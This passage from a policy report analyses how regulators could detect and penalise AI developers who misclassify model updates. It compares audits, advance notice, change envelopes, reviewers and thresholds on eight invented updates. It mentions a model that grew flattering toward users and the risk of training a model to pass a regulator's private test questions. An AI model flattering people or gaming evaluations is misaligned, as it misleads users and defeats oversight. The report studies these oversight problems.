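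The 24% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes there are five errors and that the check finds at least one. If the developer hid a single misclassified update among the 475 entries, a random sample of 25 would include it only about 5% of the time, and the expected penalty would fall to $32 million. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum fine. If the regulator fined one in four of the offences it detected, at half the maximum, the expected penalty would fall from the original $144 million to $18 million. However, reputational damage or private lawsuits could add to the developer's losses if it were caught.

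### Maximum fines and enforcement so far

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A developer might commit several violations over one update, for example by failing to publish a report and then making a false statement about it. But with a 24% chance of detection, a developer would have to commit about 40 violations before the expected penalty outweighed the $9.7 million gain in the table. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even a repeat offender would face an expected penalty of only $720,000 per violation.

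The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It gained this power on 2 August 2026, along with powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving it misleading information, which would cover a false account of an update.

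No regulator has publicly announced a fine for a misclassified model update under any of these laws. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some of the requests concerned safety, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, which could reveal undeclared updates. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

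Political pressure may lower the chance of a fine. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". Researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its new AI Act powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups involved, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

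California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies on state laws other than SB 53, according to CBS News, so it gives little indication of how the state will enforce SB 53. The profits that the state wants OpenAI to give up could far exceed $1 million, but taking back the gain alone deters cheating only if detection is certain. If a developer has a 24% chance of losing the gain and a 76% chance of keeping it, cheating is still profitable on average. To make it unprofitable, the state would have to add a fine of more than 3.2 times the gain.

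### Remedies other than fines

A regulator could suspend a developer's right to classify its own updates. After the two 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. In September 2025 it returned part of that authority, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. An AI regulator could require a third-party reviewer to confirm every classification for a year, then restore the developer's authority in stages.

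Delaying ten updates by two weeks each over a year would cost the developer in the example about $77 million. A 24% chance of that loss has an expected cost of about $18 million, more than the $9.7 million gain in the table's second case. Suspension could therefore deter a large developer even in a state that limits fines to $1 million, because the cost of delay grows with the developer's revenue. However, SB 53 doesn't provide for suspension. The European Commission can order a developer to take measures to comply with the AI Act, which might include outside confirmation of its classifications.

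The regulator needs to order the developer to carry out the missing reassessment, but this is a weak penalty because the developer should have done that work anyway. The order should also cover later updates that relied on the same evidence. In the meantime, the regulator has to decide whether the update can stay in use. The FDA let hospitals keep using Olympus's uncleared duodenoscope because they had few alternatives. An AI developer can often restore the previous version, so a regulator could more readily order it to withdraw an update. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that orders to stop using a system could hurt businesses more than fines. He expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of EU enforcement.

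Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and correct it promptly. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The FAA has a similar programme for airlines and manufacturers that promptly report inadvertent violations before the agency learns of them.

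An AI regulator should copy the EPA's condition about money. Otherwise, a developer could deliberately ship an update without a reassessment, profit from the early release and then report itself. Leniency also works only if keeping quiet is expensive. Suppose the developer in the example discovers an honest mistake that would require a $2 million reassessment if reported. With a $1 million maximum fine and a 24% chance of detection, keeping quiet would cost $240,000 on average, so the developer would have little financial reason to come forward. With a $600 million fine, it would cost $144 million on average.

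### Reasonable judgements that prove wrong

A developer can test an update carefully, give good reasons for calling it minor and still be wrong. Fining every such mistake would encourage developers to classify minor updates as major. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that the regulator will later disagree that an update is minor. If the chance of detection is 24% and any error carries a $600 million fine, the expected penalty is about $2.9 million. The developer would therefore pay $2 million for a reassessment, even if it and the regulator agreed that the update was very unlikely to cause harm.

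A fairer rule would always require the developer to correct the error, but would fine the developer only for carelessness or dishonesty. The regulator would judge the decision by what the developer knew, or should have found out, before release. It would check whether the developer had compared the update with the reference version, run the relevant tests and answered its own staff's objections. The log entry is the best evidence of this, especially if a cryptographic commitment shows that nobody has rewritten it.

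Under this rule, OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o looks like a good-faith mistake, though OpenAI was somewhat careless about the testers' doubts. An order to add the missing flattery test would have been reasonable, but a large fine would not. A second release with the same gap would deserve a large fine. Guidant, by contrast, lied to the FDA about why it had changed its defibrillator, so an allowance for honest mistakes should not have protected it.

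In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a regulator that preferred the Midas Project's reading of the ambiguous rule could require the safeguards from then on without fining OpenAI for its past conduct. But a developer that knows its own rule is ambiguous should ask the regulator before release, and it has a weaker claim to leniency if it chooses the convenient reading instead.

The regulator should judge a developer's response to a misclassification separately from the misclassification itself. A classification that was reasonable at release may be indefensible a month later, once users have reported a dangerous new ability. The developer should then have a short, fixed time to notify the regulator, perhaps the 14 days that Delaney and colleagues suggest for internal models. The regulator should be able to fine a developer that fails to do so, even if it would have excused the original mistake.

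## How do the five checks perform on the same set of updates?

Each of the five checks has its own blind spots, which are easiest to compare when all five are applied to the same updates. This section uses eight invented updates, each with a right answer, so we can count errors in both directions. In this example, one developer makes all eight, records them honestly and wants to ship every one on existing evidence.

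### Eight updates and the right answers

The first seven change a model that had a full assessment four months ago.

1. Faster serving. The developer moves the model to new chips and faster code, and the outputs stay identical. This needs no reassessment.
2. A new system prompt. It asks for shorter answers and keeps every safety instruction. This needs no reassessment either.
3. Post-training for tone. The developer gives more weight to users' ratings, and the model now flatters users in 12% of test conversations, up from 3%. It sometimes supports a user's decision to stop taking medicine. This needs a reassessment, because the old safety case assumed that the model would contradict such users.
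4. Reinforcement learning on cyber tasks. The model gains 9 points on a cyber test and completes an attack that the reference version failed. This needs a reassessment.
5. A code-execution tool. The weights stay the same, but the model can now run commands and reach the internet, which it could not do in the last assessment. This needs a reassessment.
6. Ten times more inference compute. Specialists tested the reference version at twenty times the ordinary budget and found the risk acceptable, so this needs no reassessment.
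7. A looser misuse classifier. The developer relaxes a biology filter that was refusing too many students. The safety case relied on the old setting, so this needs a reassessment.
8. A sixth small round of post-training, on an older model last assessed a year ago. Each round has added 1 point to its virology score, which has risen from 40% to 46%. This needs a reassessment, although no single round did much.

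Whether the tone update should trigger a reassessment depends on which risks the reassessment is meant to cover. It should under the European Code, which includes harmful manipulation among its risks. Under a rule concerned only with weapons and cyberattacks, the same update could ship without one.

### What each check does with them

In the sampling audit, the inspector examines 8 of the 10 risky-looking entries in the developer's log and 2 of the other 30. The notice rule requires the developer to give ten working days' warning before it adds tools, loosens safeguards, increases inference compute or trains on dangerous subjects, and to list everything else quarterly. The envelope uses the sample terms given earlier for a frontier model. The third-party reviewer sees every update, has five working days to review an ordinary one and can overrule the developer. The threshold requires a reassessment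 if any dangerous-capability score is more than 5 points above the reference version's, or if later training has used more than 10% of the original compute.

In the table, "caught" means the update goes to reassessment before release, and "delayed" means a harmless update has to wait. Each percentage is the chance that the audit includes the entry.

| Update | Needs a reassessment? | Sampling audit | Advance notice | Change envelope | Third-party reviewer | Published threshold |
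|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster serving | No | Ships | Ships | Delayed | Delayed | Ships |
| System prompt | No | Ships | Ships | Ships | Delayed | Ships |
| Tone | Yes | 7%, after release | Missed | Caught | Probably caught | Missed |
| Cyber training | Yes | 80%, after release | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Code-execution tool | Yes | 80%, after release | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
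| Inference compute | No | Ships | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed | Delayed |
| Looser classifier | Yes | 80%, after release | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Sixth small round | Yes | 7%, after release | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

These results come from hypothetical cases and do not measure how the checks perform in practice. They also assume that inspectors, regulators and reviewers recognise a wrong classification whenever they see the evidence for it, though nuclear inspectors often found similar judgements hard.

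The envelope delays faster serving, the most harmless of the eight updates, because the sample terms send anything unlisted to the regulator and don't list new chips. The regulator could fix this by adding serving changes with identical outputs. The envelope's tests would miss the looser classifier because they run on a version without the usual refusals, where relaxing a filter doesn't change the scores. The envelope catches that update only because its terms exclude looser safeguards by name.

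The threshold misses the code-execution tool and the looser classifier because neither involves training or changes the model's score on a written test. Its most wasteful mistake is on the inference update. With ten times the ordinary compute, the model scores 7 points above the reference version's published score, which was measured with the ordinary amount. The rule therefore requires a full reassessment, perhaps six weeks' work, that repeats what the specialists have already done. Recording the reference version's scores with several amounts of compute would prevent this.

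Whether a check catches the sixth small round depends on its baseline. The threshold first applies at this round, when the total gain passes 5 points. The envelope would have stopped the series at the third round, because a measured score of 43% plus the 2.6-point margin for error exceeds its 45% limit. The inspector would probably miss the sixth round, since a 1-point gain over the previous release looks safe. If the inspector picked entries by their distance from the reference version, the chance of examining this one would rise from 7% to more than 70%.

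The envelope catches all five bad updates, but that result overstates its value. It catches the tone update with a flattery test that was included only because of what happened to GPT-4o. If the same training had led the model to discourage users from seeing their friends, every score might have stayed within the limits. The mix of updates also favours the stricter checks. Five of these eight need a reassessment, whereas most of a real developer's updates would probably resemble the new system prompt, so a reviewer who held each of 40 updates for five days would mostly delay harmless ones.

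### Putting the checks in layers

A regulator could combine the checks so that each update faces the lightest suitable one. Any update that crosses a published threshold goes to reassessment. The rest ship the same day if they fit the envelope; otherwise they need ten working days' notice, during which the regulator can order a reassessment. Inspectors then audit a sample of the updates that shipped under the envelope, since no outsider has examined those updates yet.

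With the two repairs already mentioned, this arrangement would catch all five bad updates before release. The cyber training and the sixth small round cross the threshold, and the tone update fails the envelope's flattery test. The regulator receives notice of the new tool and the looser classifier and orders reassessments. Of the three harmless updates, the inference update waits two weeks for no benefit and the other two ship at once.

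The workload depends on how many updates reach each layer. We assume that 15 developers each make 40 updates a year, of which 2 cross the threshold, 10 need notice and 28 fit the envelope. We also assume the working times, except for the five days per audited entry, which is the estimate used earlier.

| Layer | Updates a year | Regulator's working days | Delay to each update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 30 | 600 (20 to review each reassessment) | About six weeks |
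| Envelope | 420 | 600 (20 to renew each envelope, twice a year) | None |
| Notice | 150 | 300 (2 for each notice) | Ten working days |
| Audit | 90 of the 420 | 450 (5 for each entry) | None |

The total is 1,950 days, or about nine full-time specialists, not counting managers, lawyers and computing. A third-party reviewer would need about 14 full-time specialists to confirm all 600 updates at five days each, so the layers don't include one. The regulator could still use a reviewer to settle disputes over what a rule means.

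Understaffing the notice layer probably costs much more in delay than it saves on staff. For the large developer in the earlier example, ten two-week waits would cost about $77 million a year. Nine specialists at $400,000 each would cost the regulator $3.6 million. If hiring more people to read notices halved the wait, it would save that developer about $38 million.

A fault that no test covers can still pass through the envelope. An audit of 6 out of 28 entries has only a 21% chance of including that update, and the audit happens after people have already used the update. A developer can also write a misleading notice, as Guidant did, or leave an update out of the log. None of the layers can correct a bad reference assessment, because they all compare the update with it.

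### What others have proposed

Several groups have published plans that combine checks, mostly for whole companies and new models. One of the most detailed, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which criticised California's law as too weak. The plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and station examiners at each company, like the Federal Reserve's permanent teams at the largest banks.

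Private verifiers could join later, in three phases. In the first, only the government would examine developers. In the second, each developer would also choose one accredited verifier for each type of risk. In the third, two verifiers would cover each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. The government would still conduct a share of the examinations itself. A marked difference between two examinations would prompt a review. The regulator would also have a regular measure of how often examiners disagree, which none of the industries discussed earlier publishes. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer.

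The plan does less to check individual updates. Developers would report, within four business days, only "material" changes in how far AI has automated their own research, so the cyber training, the new tool and the looser classifier might not trigger a report. However, each framework would have to state when the developer notifies the federal authorities, and the regulator could use that clause to require notice of updates. ARI gives no estimate of staff or inspection hours.

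Congress has a similar bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, the bill would require annual audits of large developers. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by licensed verifiers. The verifiers would judge whether the developer's framework was adequate as well as whether the developer had followed it, while Illinois's audits check only compliance.

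Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would combine testing, public reports on new models and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. None of the eight updates would clearly meet that standard. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) goes further by calling for mandatory vetting to decide whether a frontier model is safe to release, but this vetting would also need a rule for updates.

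### The case for lighter rules

Some supporters of lighter rules accept some regulation. John Bailey, in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. A list of permitted training methods and a 5-point threshold are both prescriptive rules that could be out of date within a year, which is one reason for an envelope to expire after six months.

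A version closer to Bailey's starting point would keep the change log, the quarterly list and the audits, and drop the waiting periods and thresholds. The regulator would need three or four specialists for the audits, and no update would be delayed. In the example, the weighted audit would find two or three of the five bad updates on average, all after release. That might be an acceptable tradeoff for faults a developer can reverse, such as flattery, but it is a poor one for the looser biology filter, because a rollback can't undo the harm.

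Another objection, made by Howell (2026) in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, is that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing frontier models, and that developers shouldn't have to manage risk alone. A hospital regulator may be the best judge of whether an update makes a medical product worse, but no industry regulator oversees an anonymous attacker. Rules on use can also be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

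Some critics worry more about the regulator's power than about compliance costs. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, prefers private verification of safety claims. He writes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a licensing body would concentrate too much power over a general-purpose technology and face political pressure from all sides. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* warns that a government with wide discretion could shut down models whose output it dislikes, and recommends a clear threshold for government action and a hearing before a judge.

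Recent events support this concern. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They conclude that Congress should create an expert agency, which Ball opposes, but they share his dislike of improvised decisions. In the layered design, the notice period carries the greatest risk of abuse, because an official could use it to delay an update from a rival or an unpopular company. The regulator should therefore have to give written reasons for any delay, tied to the safety case, and let the update proceed if it misses the deadline. The developer should be able to appeal to a court quickly.

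### Smaller developers

Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, called Illinois's audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The audits apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the companies he described would not need one now. His objection is stronger for a company just above that threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that logs, notices and envelope tests cost every developer $5 million a year. That would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.025% for one with $20 billion.

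The rules may also cover more models over time. Analysts expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition puts unnecessary rules on relatively benign models. Revenue limits reduce this problem, but they exempt a small company even if its model is dangerous. Raising the compute threshold as the frontier moves would work better for most of the rules, as long as the list of changes that always require notice stayed the same.

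A shortage of reviewers could hurt new developers even if the rules are modest. Amuse on X compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. Only established developers can book reviewers years ahead. This is another argument for layering the checks so that most updates need no outside reviewer, and for letting an update proceed when the review deadline passes.

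### Duplicated state duties

California, New York and Illinois all require, or will soon require, a report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model. The paperwork overlaps enough that OpenAI wrote one framework to fit all three laws, and Delaney and colleagues designed a single template for reports on internal use that suits California, New York and the European Code. But some details differ, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days in California and, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 72 hours in Illinois.

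Conflicting definitions would be a bigger problem than repeated forms. If states interpreted "substantially modified" differently, the new code-execution tool could be a minor update in one state and a major one in another, and the developer would in practice have to follow the strictest interpretation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar concern about differing definitions of AI products from Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association. He also argued that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) calls for a federal law that overrides state laws.

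Overriding state rules has a drawback if the federal rule is weak or slow to change. At the same panel, the Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that less than two weeks earlier, Trahan had called for a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in place. ARI would let developers meet a state duty by complying with a federal one that covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. For model updates, the states could remove much of the duplication without waiting for Congress by accepting the same change log and publishing one shared set of examples of substantial modifications.

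### The security of shared information

The layered design would put the change logs of all the leading developers in one office. Those logs would list unreleased abilities, known weaknesses in filters and the questions a model had to fail before it could be released. A spy or criminal who broke in would learn more than they could by breaking into any single company. A developer that saw the regulator's private test questions could also train its model to pass them.

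ARI would keep its filings on automated research confidential, protect them according to their sensitivity and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. The regulator could also reduce the risk by collecting less. It needs the reasons for a classification and the test results, but it can leave the weights with the developer, keep only their hashes and have inspectors run sensitive tests on the developer's premises. It should store its private questions separately from the logs and replace them regularly. These precautions require time and money beyond the nine specialists, and a small state office would find them harder to afford than a federal agency would.
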